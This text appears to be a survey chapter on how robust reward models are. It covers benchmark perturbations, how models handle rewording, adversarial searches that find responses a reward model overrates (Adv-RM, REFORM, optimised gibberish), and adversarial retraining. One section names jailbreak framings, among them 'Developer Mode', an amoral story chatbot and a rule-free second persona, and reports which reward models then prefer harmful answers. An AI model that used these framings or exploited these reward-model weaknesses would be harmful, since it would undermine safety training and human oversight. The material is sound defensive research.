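Wu and colleagues tested seven scalar reward models, with 3 to 27 billion parameters, and three generative ones, with 8 or 70 billion. All ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024. The table gives the accuracy of four of them before and after some of the changes. The starting figures vary because each change applies to a different part of RewardBench.

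| Change | Skywork-Llama-8B | Skywork-Gemma-27B | InternLM2-20B | Skywork-Critic-70B (generative) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random web address added | 92 → 89% | 85 → 83% | 89 → 88% | 93 → 93% |
| Paraphrase | 91 → 75% | 83 → 68% | 88 → 80% | 92 → 82% |
| Look-alike characters | 90 → 59% | 83 → 63% | 88 → 53% | 92 → 59% |
| Prompt in cipher (letters shifted by 13) | 91 → 66% | 79 → 60% | 92 → 68% | 95 → 86% |
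| Correct code marked "bad", incorrect code "good" | 93 → 22% | 80 → 39% | 96 → 56% | 99 → 42% |
| Both programs marked "bad" | 93 → 93% | 80 → 60% | 96 → 94% | 99 → 99% |
| Mathematics answer formats swapped | 95 → 73% | 91 → 71% | 94 → 95% | 97 → 83% |

The look-alike characters come from other alphabets, such as a Cyrillic letter that looks the same as a Latin "e". A reader would not notice the substitution, yet three of these four models fell to within ten points of random guessing. With misleading comments in the code, eight of the ten models did worse than guessing. Most of them could still handle pairs in which both programs had the comment "bad", so the comment's presence alone did not cause the errors. The models apparently used the comment as a judgment of the code's quality.

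The format swap exposed an artefact in RewardBench's mathematics pairs. The correct solution always gives its final answer in a box and the incorrect one gives it under a heading, so a reward model could score well by recognising the box. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the reasoning unchanged, Skywork-Llama-8B fell from just above 95% to 73%, while InternLM2-20B was unaffected. A model relying only on format would have fallen to about 5%, so Skywork-Llama-8B evidently used the content as well.

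Of the 28 changes, 18 also altered which scalar model was most accurate. Larger models and generative models were not reliably more robust to the changes. Some changes that barely affected accuracy still shifted the scores substantially, which could destabilise reinforcement learning because it trains on the scores themselves.

### Losses of confidence

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much each change lowered the Bradley-Terry probability of the chosen response. This captures cases in which the reward model still prefers the right response, but barely, which a count of reversed rankings would miss. To get an effect size, the paper divided the average drop by the standard deviation of the drops. To test whether the drop could be due to chance, it randomly flipped the signs of the individual drops many times and counted how often the resulting average was as extreme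 as the real one.

An audit of 26 reward models applied ten changes to pairs from RM-Bench. On the chat pairs, extra spaces around punctuation in the prompt significantly lowered the confidence of 3 models, and a stray web link did so for 13. Changes to the responses affected more models. Replacing words with synonyms affected 20, and translating the responses into another language affected 22.

In the audit by Zang and colleagues, four models had no significant loss from any of the ten changes, including Skywork-Gemma-27B, which lost 15 points of accuracy on paraphrases in the tests by Wu and colleagues. The two studies used different pairs and measured different things, and a model with low confidence to begin with has little to lose. Zang and colleagues also found that judgments of mathematics and code were much steadier than judgments of chat and safety, whereas Wu and colleagues recorded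 some of their largest drops on code. This is probably because Wu and colleagues designed changes specifically for code, such as the misleading comments, while Zang and colleagues used only general changes.

Zang and colleagues also checked whether these weaknesses affect policies. They chose five reward models with low measured risk and five with high risk. With each model, they used PPO to train one policy on ordinary prompts and another on prompts with added noise, steering the second towards responses in altered styles. GPT-5 then compared the two policies, with instructions to ignore style and format. The riskier the reward model, the worse the second policy did against the first (rank correlation −0.88). Picking models from the two extremes makes a strong correlation easier to obtain, and GPT-5 compared only policies trained with the same reward model. The result suggests that noisy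 training harms a policy less when its reward model is robust, but it doesn't show that robust reward models produce better policies overall.

### Jailbreak wording

A jailbreak is a prompt that tries to get a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse. In most of RewardBench's safety pairs, the chosen response refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies. Wu and colleagues put these requests inside four well-known jailbreak prompts and measured how often each reward model still preferred the refusal. The first prompt tells the assistant to act as if it were in "Developer Mode". The second casts it as an amoral chatbot in a story, and the third as a fictional computer that obeys every command. The fourth asks for an extra answer from a second persona that has no rules.

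| Reward model | Plain request | Developer Mode | Amoral chatbot | Obedient computer | Second persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-3B | 91% | 96% | 90% | 89% | 91% |
| GRM-8B | 89% | 55% | 58% | 39% | 55% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 91% | 95% | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| URM-8B | 87% | 93% | 75% | 81% | 88% |
| QRM-8B | 82% | 97% | 90% | 78% | 75% |
| InternLM2-20B | 87% | 88% | 32% | 47% | 86% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 93% | 86% | 79% | 85% | 86% |
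| Skywork-Critic-8B (generative) | 91% | 96% | 96% | 90% | 94% |
| Skywork-Critic-70B (generative) | 92% | 98% | 89% | 89% | 95% |
| Self-taught-evaluator-70B (generative) | 91% | 67% | 8% | 12% | 61% |

Seven of the ten models stayed at 75% accuracy or above throughout. The other three failed badly on at least two of the prompts, and Meta's Self-taught-evaluator preferred the harmful answer about nine times out of ten when the request came inside a story. Accuracy on the plain requests did not predict these failures. Self-taught-evaluator scored 91% on them, the same as three models whose accuracy hardly changed. Size does not explain the failures either. GRM-3B was stable while the larger GRM-8B was not, and one of the two 70-billion-parameter judges stayed accurate while the other's accuracy fell sharply.

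This kind of failure matters when a developer includes jailbreak prompts in reinforcement learning to teach a policy to refuse them, because a reward model that prefers the harmful answer would teach the policy to comply. A good result on these four prompts is less informative than a failure because they circulated publicly, and a reward model's developers may have trained it on them or on similar ones. Wu and colleagues expect more damage from wording that a trained adversary tailors to a particular model.

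### A penalty on differences between paraphrases

To make a reward model more robust, Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B paraphrase every response in the training data and penalised the reward model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. They trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people rate single responses, so the basic loss is the squared difference between the model's score and the rating s. With ỹ as the paraphrase of response y, the full loss is

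(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

They set the coefficient α to 10. Suppose a response has a rating of 3, and the model scores it 3.2 but its paraphrase 2.2. The first term is 0.04 and the second is 10. If the model instead scores both versions 2.7, the first term rises to 0.09 and the second falls to 0. The total is therefore much lower for a model that is slightly wrong about both versions than for one that is nearly right about the original but scores the paraphrase differently.

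A second model was trained to test whether extra data alone would help. Its training data included each paraphrase as a separate example with the same rating as the original. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs and then on the altered ones.

| Category | Standard training | Paraphrases as extra data | Paraphrase penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6 → 78.3% | 93.0 → 80.8% | 90.5 → 82.6% |
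| Chat Hard | 70.6 → 54.1% | 67.5 → 54.6% | 66.4 → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6 → 75.3% | 79.8 → 72.6% | 78.9 → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6 → 65.9% | 85.2 → 67.0% | 84.9 → 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the drop for both Chat and Chat Hard. It lowered accuracy on the original pairs by 1.7 to 5.7 points and, in three of the four categories, raised accuracy on the altered pairs by 3.2 to 4.3 points. The penalty raises overall accuracy on Chat if more than about 42% of the inputs in use resemble the altered pairs, and on Chat Hard if more than about 54% do. Wu and colleagues regard accuracy on the altered pairs as the better guide to quality, because artefacts such as the boxed answers can inflate accuracy on the originals. However, the altered pairs include ciphers and other changes that few users would make.

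Safety is the exception. The penalised model's accuracy drops less on safety only because it starts lower, and it is still less accurate than the standard model after the inputs are changed. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because HelpSteer2 has no explicit safety examples. But HelpSteer2 has no explicit code or mathematics examples either, and the penalty did help with reasoning.

The penalty helped mainly on changes the model had not trained on. In Chat Hard, it barely reduced the drop from paraphrases (from 6.6 points to 6.4), but it cut the average drop from all the other changes from 17.1 points to 8.9. Strengthening the penalty also made the model progressively more robust to a prompt that includes the chosen response and an instruction to ignore it, a change that has little in common with paraphrasing.

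Wu and colleagues then used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses and to choose responses for further training of the policy. Llama-3-70B, acting as judge, preferred the results from the penalised reward model to those from the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. Among responses of nearly equal length, it preferred them in 52% to 58% of comparisons. Llama-3-70B had also generated the training paraphrases, so a judgment from people or an unrelated model would be stronger evidence.

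### When a change in wording justifies a change in ranking

A reversed ranking is an error only if the reasons for the original ranking still hold after the text is changed. Some of the changes in reWordBench do not guarantee this. In the ocean example, conversion to speech and back turns "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", which no longer clearly names two animals. The rejected response now has "sharps" in place of "sharks" but still mentions whales and dolphins, so a reward model that now prefers it may be right. Wu and colleagues required the altered texts to be similar to the originals according to an automatic measure, but a text can easily score as similar even when one important word has changed.

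A drop in a reward model's accuracy or confidence on altered responses may be partly justified. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, one reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. A random word can ruin a correct answer, so part of that drop may be appropriate. Translation can also narrow the difference between two responses. If a user writes in English and both responses are in a language the user cannot read, it matters less which is better, so lower confidence is reasonable.

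Ciphers test a different ability, which is decoding the prompt. If a reward model cannot do that, its errors reveal little about how it handles wording. Jailbreaks do change the literal request, since the user now asks for a character who never refuses. The refusal should still rank higher, because the answer could do just as much harm when it is framed as a story.

Misleading comments make code worse, so a lower score for a correct program that contains them is justified. The correct program should still score higher than the other program, which does not work.

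Training a reward model to ignore wording can therefore go too far. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to make reward models respond to changes in quality and ignore other changes. A language model lists the attributes that determine the quality of an answer to a given question, such as accuracy or relevance, then rewrites answers to make one attribute better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. The method also pairs two answers with an unrelated question. Neither is useful there, so the reward model learns to treat them as a tie, whatever their length or style.

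This design does not require listing shortcuts in advance. It raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4%, with the largest gains in safety, and improved robustness on reWordBench. But it depends on the language model to identify the right attributes, which can change with the request. For example, length is irrelevant to many questions but matters when the user has asked for one sentence.

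### Prompts that call for a different ranking

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust their rankings when the user's wishes change. The benchmark has 1,097 cases in chat, writing, reasoning and safety. Each case has four responses to the same task that differ in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that that response fits better than the other three. In one case, a short, formal response fits a request for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, while a long, casual one fits a request for an explanation at a safety workshop for teenagers. Each case has twelve prompts in total, because each of the four original prompts has two paraphrases.

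A model's ranking of the responses should change when the prompt expresses a different preference, but not when the same preference is reworded. Zhou and Li therefore measure both accuracy and consistency, since neither is enough alone. They count a model as consistent only if it ranks all four responses in the same order under all three wordings. A reward model that always ranked the responses in the same order, whatever preference the prompt stated, would be perfectly consistent, but it would get exactly half the pairs right and pick the best of four a quarter of the time, the same as guessing.

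| Reward model | Pair accuracy | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed taste (calculated) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B, scalar | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring one at a time | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring one at a time | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

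None of the 24 models tested beat the best figures here for pair accuracy or best of four. An 8-billion-parameter scalar model matched a judge almost thirty times its size on accuracy and was far more consistent. The judges were more accurate when they saw all four responses together, but their rankings then varied greatly with the wording. The consistency measure is strict, though, because a swap between third and fourth place counts as a failure even if the top choice stays the same.

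Zhou and Li present the gap between pair accuracy and best-of-four accuracy as a further weakness, but much of it comes from the format, as with RewardBench 2. If the three comparisons needed to pick the best of four were independent, a pair accuracy of 70% would give only 34%, so 49% is better than it looks. Counting ties as mistakes also lowers the scores of judges that rate one response at a time. A small Qwen judge used this way got only 43.8% of pairs right.

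The best scalar model did better on chat and safety (about 73% of pairs) than on writing (68%) or reasoning (66%). All the mathematics and code responses had to be correct, so they differed only in style. Zhou and Li suggest that such responses leave less room for clear differences in style.

The preferences in RMGAP are explicit enough that the benchmark partly tests whether reward models follow instructions about style. This fits Malik and colleagues' earlier finding that a leading Skywork model did much worse on precise instructions than on safety. Language models wrote RMGAP's prompts and responses, and people inspected only a fifth of the data, so some labels may not match what real users would choose.

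Users often leave their preferences unstated. *Personalized RewardBench* tests this case with 2,830 questions from different users, each with a list of points the user wanted addressed. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a "chosen" response that addresses those points and a "rejected" one that avoids them. Gemini 3 Flash also had the best result in any subject area, 75.9%. But in the main test the reward models saw neither the list nor any information about the user. The figure therefore measures how often a general judgment of quality matches one person's wishes, and a lower figure would not necessarily mean a worse reward model. Human raters also gave the rejected responses somewhat lower marks for general helpfulness (4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, against about 4.9 for the chosen ones), which may account for some of the correct rankings.

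Most of the reward models became less accurate when given the user's past questions, because they had not learned to use such information. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely preferences, accuracy recovered and often exceeded its original level, so a reward model can sometimes apply a preference that it cannot infer.

### From one preference dataset to another

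Preference datasets differ in their prompts, their responses and the people or models that labelled them, so switching datasets changes several of these at once. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* studies such switches in weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from labels produced by a smaller one. Researchers use this setup to imitate a future in which people must supervise models more capable than themselves.

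The researchers used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They divided each training set in half and trained a small "teacher" on the original labels of the first half. For each pair in the second half, the teacher gave a probability q that the first response was better. The large model, or student, then learned to produce a similar probability p by minimising

−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p)

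They tested the student on held-out pairs from the same dataset and, without further training, on the other two in its category. These are the results for Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on HelpSteer3:

| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, teacher's labels | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, teacher's labels with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
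| Large model, original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model, original labels from the dataset in each column | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The ordinary student beat its teacher on HelpSteer3 but did little better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful. A developer who tested only on HelpSteer3 would have seen an improvement and no sign of this failure.

The change of dataset lowered scores more than the teacher's labels did. Averaged over all the moves between datasets, it lowered scores by 5.2 points with original labels, and the teacher's labels lowered an ordinary student's score by only another 1.2. Even with the original HelpSteer3 labels, the large model scored 11.6 points lower on Anthropic Helpful than a model trained on that dataset. Ordinary students also beat their own teachers on unfamiliar datasets in 22 of 24 cases, by about 2.4 points on average. They transfer poorly mostly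 in the sense that they score below models trained on the new data, and reward models with good labels do too.

Some of that gap may reflect different preferences rather than error. The chosen responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Several people graded each HelpSteer3 pair, while GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback. If the labellers of two datasets wanted different things, no single ranking could satisfy both, and the study cannot separate this from a reward model's failure to recognise the same qualities in unfamiliar text.

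**Anchoring.** The proposed remedy rests on the idea that a pretrained model already represents many features useful for judging responses, and that training on one dataset replaces some of them with features peculiar to that dataset. The researchers keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and add a penalty to the student's loss:

λ × (average squared difference between the student's and the copy's internal representations)

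The penalty compares the reward model's final-layer representations of the tokens in both responses with the copy's representations of the same tokens. The paraphrase penalty instead compares one model's scores for two texts. Training takes about 14% longer, and the copy is not needed afterward.

Anchoring reduced the average shortfall against models trained on the new dataset from 6.4 points to 5.5. It cut the extra loss from the teacher's labels from 1.2 points to 0.2 but left the loss from the change of dataset. In one case, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored lower on Anthropic Helpful with anchoring (56.8%) than without it (59.4%, the same as its teacher). A large Qwen model with the original labels scored only 58.4%, so better labels would not have solved the problem.

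Anchoring seems to help more by limiting how the student changes than by limiting how much it changes. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* tests this with the Llama student from the table. On Anthropic Helpful, anchoring raised the student's accuracy to 8.2 points above the teacher's, compared with 3.8 for stopping training early and 4.2 for penalising changes to the weights instead of the representations. The weight penalty did slightly better than anchoring on UltraFeedback (9.0 points against 7.9). Making the anchoring penalty 10 or 100 times stronger reduced accuracy on all three datasets, so the student does need to move away from the pretrained model.

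The gains carried over to a small test of selecting the best of four UltraFeedback responses, where anchored students were correct 2.2 percentage points more often than ordinary ones. The researchers did not use these reward models to train a policy.

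## Responses found by searching against the reward model

A program can search for a reward model's errors by generating responses, reading their scores and moving towards those that the model overrates. Testers can list typing errors, jailbreaks and new subjects without access to the reward model, but a search uses the model's scores and so can find errors that nobody thought to list. Researchers use such searches to measure robustness and to collect examples for retraining.

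### Why an attack needs two responses

An attack on an image classifier needs only one picture. If a tester alters a few pixels in a photograph of a cat and the classifier labels it a dog, the label is wrong. A reward model's score for a single response can't be wrong in this way, because only the differences between scores for the same prompt have meaning. A high score is an error only if some better response scores lower. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, therefore count an attack as successful when it produces two responses to the same prompt, y₁ and y₂, such that

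r(x, y₁) > r(x, y₂) while gold(x, y₁) < gold(x, y₂)

The gold reward can come from a large reward model, a language-model judge or people.

An attack can meet this standard criterion by accident. A reward model with 75% pair accuracy gets a quarter of ordinary pairs wrong, and each of those errors would count as a success even if the two responses were almost equally good. Bukharin and colleagues therefore add a strict criterion, which compares the attacking response with the starting model's usual responses to the prompt. The reward model must score the attacking response above the average score of the usual responses, and its gold reward must be more than 1.96 standard deviations below their average gold reward. If the usual gold rewards average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the attacking response needs a gold reward below about 1.0. If those rewards are normally distributed, only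 about 2.5% of the usual responses would score that low.

The strict criterion requires numerical gold rewards for many responses, so the researchers applied it only where a gold reward model supplied them. They used the standard criterion when people or language models were the judges.

### A second reward model to flag suspects

A search for high scores alone would find many good responses, because a useful reward model tends to score them highly. The search also needs some sign that a response is bad, and asking people to judge every candidate would be too slow. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, gets this sign from a second reward model. If the reward model being tested scores a response highly and the second model scores it very low, the tested model may well be wrong.

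Adv-RM uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write such responses. Let r₁ be the target's score and r₂ the comparison model's, both rescaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward for the language model is

r₁ − λr₂, if r₁ is above the target's average for the prompt

r₁ − C, otherwise

The constant C is large enough that a response below the target's average always gets a lower reward than one above it. The researchers tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12.

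λ is large because two reward models can both rate a response as good but give it different scores. Suppose response A scores 4 from the target and 1 from the comparison model, while response B scores 0.5 and −2. Simple subtraction favours A (3 against 2.5), although both models score A above average. Multiplying the comparison model's score by a λ of 10 before subtracting gives −6 for A and 20.5 for B, so the search moves towards B, which only the target scores above average.

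Bukharin and colleagues first tested the method with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model. The target and the comparison model had 8 billion parameters each and learned from the same gold-labelled pairs in different orders. The search met the strict criterion on 92.9% of the prompts it had trained on and on all 128 new ones. The rate on the training prompts fell to 16.4% with equal weights on the two scores, and to zero without the requirement that the target's score be above average.

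Older methods for attacking text classifiers were much less successful. Replacing words with synonyms met the standard criterion on 18.8% of the new prompts and never met the strict one, because such small changes rarely make a response much worse.

The researchers also tried ordinary over-optimisation, training a policy against the target for three times the duration that gave the best results. The policy's responses met the strict criterion on only 1.3% of new prompts. They had quirks such as excessive formatting, but many were still good. A deliberate search can find much worse errors than a policy reaches in a training run of this length, so a high attack success rate does not by itself mean that training will go wrong.

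### Results on three leading reward models

Bukharin and colleagues searched against three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people judged about 50 pairs per method for each reward model, without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models judged pairs for 128 prompts.

| Target | Success, judged by people | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B | Weakness found |
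|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | High scores for repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron-70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | High scores despite nonsense in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | High scores for text without punctuation |

By human judgment, synonym replacement succeeded 13% to 20% of the time and over-optimisation 18% to 24%. With so few pairs, Adv-RM's rates of 83% and 79% are uncertain by about ten points either way, but its lead over the other methods is far larger than that.

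People counted 83% of the attacks on Llama-Nemotron-70B as successful, while Llama 405B counted only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that adversarial responses can fool language-model judges too. A developer who relied on Llama 405B would have thought Llama-Nemotron-70B far more robust than it was. Language-model judges can also overcount successful attacks. DeepSeek-R1 counted 56% of the synonym replacements against the Skywork model as successful, while people counted 20%.

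Skywork-Gemma-27B did well under the fixed changes in the audit by Zang and colleagues. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, but the contrast is expected because a search adapts to the model being tested, while fixed changes are the same for every model.

The weaknesses were largely specific to each model. Adversarial responses found by searching against one model transferred only weakly between the Skywork model and the others, and not at all between the two Nemotron models. Responses found against one reward model are therefore a poor test of another.

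A weakness can be specific to certain prompts. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) tests process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Token sequences optimised against a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model received high scores on the eight 2024 competition problems used to optimise them, but did not raise the scores on eight problems from 2025. But the search policy trained in Bukharin and colleagues' experiments also succeeded on new prompts, perhaps because it could write a different response for each.

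### When disagreement indicates low quality

Adv-RM relies on disagreement between reward models to identify bad responses. Bukharin and colleagues tested this with the gold reward model. The correlation between disagreement and gold reward was −0.70 among responses from the search, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses from the starting model, where disagreement was almost no help in predicting quality. The target reward model gave the two sets similar scores, so its scores do not explain the difference.

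Part of the contrast is expected, because disagreement varies less among ordinary responses and a narrow range weakens any correlation. Even so, strong disagreement is a useful warning, and mild disagreement is mostly noise. This supports using disagreement to find adversarial examples, but is a reason to be cautious about subtracting it from the reward throughout policy training, as some ensemble methods do.

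### Retraining on the responses found

The search produces rejected responses for new preference pairs. Bukharin and colleagues kept a response only if the target reward model scored it above average and the disagreement was unusually high. They paired it with an ordinary response that the target also scored above average, and labelled the ordinary one as chosen. Nobody checked these labels, which is reasonable if nearly every response found is bad. If only 80% were bad, up to a fifth of the new labels could be wrong.

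They added about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, searched against it, and repeated the process. The reward models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the same method could repair the three leading models.

With human-labelled preference data, policies kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many training steps as with an ordinary reward model. With gold labels, the peak gold reward rose only slightly, but the policy lost less of it later. The main benefit is therefore a longer period of safe training, which helps because developers without a gold reward cannot see exactly when to stop.

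The change raised the overall RewardBench score only slightly, from 83.3% to 84.0%. Scores rose about three points on the hard chat questions and fell about one point on the ordinary ones. A developer using this benchmark to choose between the two reward models would have had little reason to prefer the more robust one.

An ordinary run took 224 GPU-hours, 32 for the reward model and 192 for the policy. Each round of searching and retraining took another 224. The best results came from two rounds, which tripled the total to 672 GPU-hours.

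Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting policies worse. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the reward model overfits because the responses found by the search are too alike. If most of the new rejected responses lacked punctuation, for example, the reward model could learn to overvalue punctuation. This would resemble the overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues saw with lists and flattery.

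A simpler method, RRM, came fairly close to Adv-RM's performance. It adds training pairs in which one response comes from an unrelated prompt, so it needs no search. Training was less stable with RRM than with Adv-RM, but a developer could combine the two.

### When the attack no longer succeeds

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds of searching and retraining, when the search no longer succeeded. They had run the search again on each new reward model, which is a harder test than reusing the old responses. But they used the same search method that had produced the training examples, and it could have failed for reasons other than the reward model being repaired.

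The search relies on disagreement between the target and comparison models, so it can miss errors that both make. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It could be serious in their experiment with gold labels, where the two models differed only in the order of their training data, because Eisenstein and colleagues found signs that reward models with the same pretraining share errors. The search may also miss an error because it never samples a response that reveals it.

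Researchers who study image classifiers have dealt with this problem for years. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete, with knowledge of how it works. It likens a final adaptive attack to evaluation on test data. By the same analogy, a search that supplies training examples and determines when training stops is closer to validation data, so a reward model's success against it will tend to overstate the model's robustness. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to non-adaptive attacks necessary but not sufficient.

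*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a way to check whether an attack is strong enough. The tester modifies the defended model so that it is guaranteed to have a weakness, then runs the same attack on it. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the original model is not good evidence of robustness. A developer could test a search against a reward model in the same way, by adding a bonus for some arbitrary flaw and checking whether the search finds responses with that flaw.

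What a search finds also depends on the kind of text it can produce. Adv-RM starts from a language model and produces mostly readable text. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top-ranked model on RewardBench 2 scored optimised nonsense above GPT-5's answers for 97.6% of responses in one version of the test and 100% in another, but never scored random nonsense above them.

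### Using the reward model to find its own failures

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, don't use a comparison model. Their method, REFORM, searches for responses whose scores contradict the quality that the researchers can largely assume in advance. A language model trained on the preference data writes good responses, and another, trained on the same data with the labels reversed, writes bad ones. At each step, REFORM scores the five most likely continuations with the reward model and steers the good responses towards low scores and the bad ones towards high scores, while keeping the text reasonably fluent.

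REFORM finds good responses that the reward model underrates, which Adv-RM does not look for. In one example, a user asks for help with a cyberattack. The search produced a refusal in erratic capitals, and the reward model gave it a lower score (−1.2) than a response that described methods of attack (2.1). Training on such scores could teach a policy that some refusals are worse than compliance.

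The search was better than random changes and prompts based on known features at finding good responses that the reward model underrated, but it had no such advantage at finding bad responses that the model overrated. When the search considered ten or more continuations at each step, it found more of these, but they were less readable.

Pathmanathan and Huang search for variants of only the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss. Their earlier work on poisoned training data suggested that these pairs have the most influence on what a reward model learns. Pairs with a low loss have little further effect on the weights, so this influence presumably comes earlier in training. They make two new pairs from each selected pair. In one, an underrated good response is preferred to the original rejected response, and in the other, the original chosen response is preferred to an overrated bad one.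 This enlarged Anthropic's Helpful-Harmless dataset from 42,537 to 46,790 pairs, whereas RRM expanded it eightfold.

The new pairs worked only when combined with the old ones. On BeaverTails, a dataset of safety preferences, the original reward model had a held-out pair accuracy of 68.8%. Retraining from scratch on the combined data gave 67.0%, but training the original model further on only the new pairs reduced accuracy to 51.5%, barely better than guessing. On the Helpful-Harmless data, full retraining reduced accuracy from 63.3% to 62.7%. Each test had 512 pairs, so the losses from full retraining were about nine pairs on BeaverTails and three on Helpful-Harmless, and could be due to chance.

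To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had Llama-3-70B pad the responses or capitalise, repeat or misspell harmful words in them, then measured how much the reward model's accuracy fell. REFORM improved robustness by 35% to 45% on average with reward models built on Mistral-7B and Qwen-14B, although it did slightly worse on capitals. If these figures are relative, a 20% loss of accuracy would shrink to between 11% and 13%. This is better evidence than rerunning the same search would give, because the test changes came from a different source, but nobody adapted those changes to the retrained model.

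If a reward model accepts good responses in strange formats, such as erratic capitals, a policy has less reason to avoid those formats. Pathmanathan and Huang argue that the starting model rarely writes this way and that the KL penalty keeps the policy close to it. Their policies remained readable under best-of-16, PPO and DPO, and Gemini rated their responses slightly less harmful. Their argument still depends on the strength of the KL penalty. They do not claim universal robustness, and they note that finding every possible failure with their method may be infeasible.

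### Protection against other kinds of attack

A reward model trained to resist one attack could still be vulnerable to others. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) tested this in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* by training 3-billion-parameter reward models in several ways and running the same four attacks on each.

Three of the four attacks edit a rejected response until it scores above the chosen one. One makes simple changes to letters and words, one swaps tokens using the reward model's gradients, and one makes natural-sounding swaps suggested by another language model. Each could run for up to 512 steps of 256 candidates, about 131,000 per response. The fourth attack inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeds if the score rises at all. The attacks used 100 prompts from RewardBench 2 that all the models had already ranked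 correctly.

The table gives the attack success rate for each kind of training at medium strength.

| Training against | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Natural-sounding swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% | 2.33% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% | 2.04% |
| Small shifts in the token representations | 89.0% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 1.99% |
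| Inserted sentences | 85.0% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 0.03% |
| Differences between paraphrases | 92.7% | 94.0% | 98.7% | 2.23% |
| All of these except paraphrases | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% | 0.03% |

Training against one attack protected against some other attacks much better than others. Training against gradient-guided swaps lowered the success rate of simple edits by almost 20 points but barely affected inserted sentences. Training against inserted sentences almost eliminated that attack and lowered the success rate of simple edits by about eight points. Combined training was the most robust overall, but natural-sounding swaps still succeeded 97% of the time.

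Success rates alone understate the benefit, because training also made the successful attacks harder. The combination raised the average number of steps from 98 to 276 for simple edits and from 49 to 83 for natural-sounding swaps, counting each failure as 512 steps. Such comparisons depend on the amount of searching. On a document-retrieval model, training against simple edits appeared to cut their success rate to 9% under a small search, but a larger search still succeeded 78% of the time.

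More training against one kind of attack did not always help against another. Training with small shifts in the token representations slightly lowered the success rate of inserted sentences at medium strength, but raised it to about 4% at both weaker and stronger settings. In models that rank documents, training against inserted sentences made simple edits and gradient-guided swaps slightly more successful. Protection that transfers between attacks in one kind of model may therefore not transfer in another.

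Training on paraphrases gave little protection against any of the searches, though a similar penalty helped against the fixed changes that Wu and colleagues tested. The two studies used different data and penalty strengths, but their results are compatible, because a reward model can score ordinary rewordings more consistently and still have errors that a long search will find.

These experiments have no gold reward to confirm that an edited response is still worse than the chosen one. Dozens of swaps may change a response's meaning, and Tamber and colleagues acknowledge that some natural-sounding swaps are legitimate. In some of the successes with those swaps, the response may therefore have really improved. This matters less for inserted sentences, since an unrelated sentence rarely improves an answer.

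Neither larger models nor ordinary preference data reliably provided robustness. Tamber and colleagues also attacked three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which were trained on 26 million preference pairs. Simple edits succeeded against 86.0% of responses for the 1-billion-parameter model, 57.3% for the 3-billion one and 84.0% for the 8-billion one. Resistance to inserted sentences fell as model size increased.

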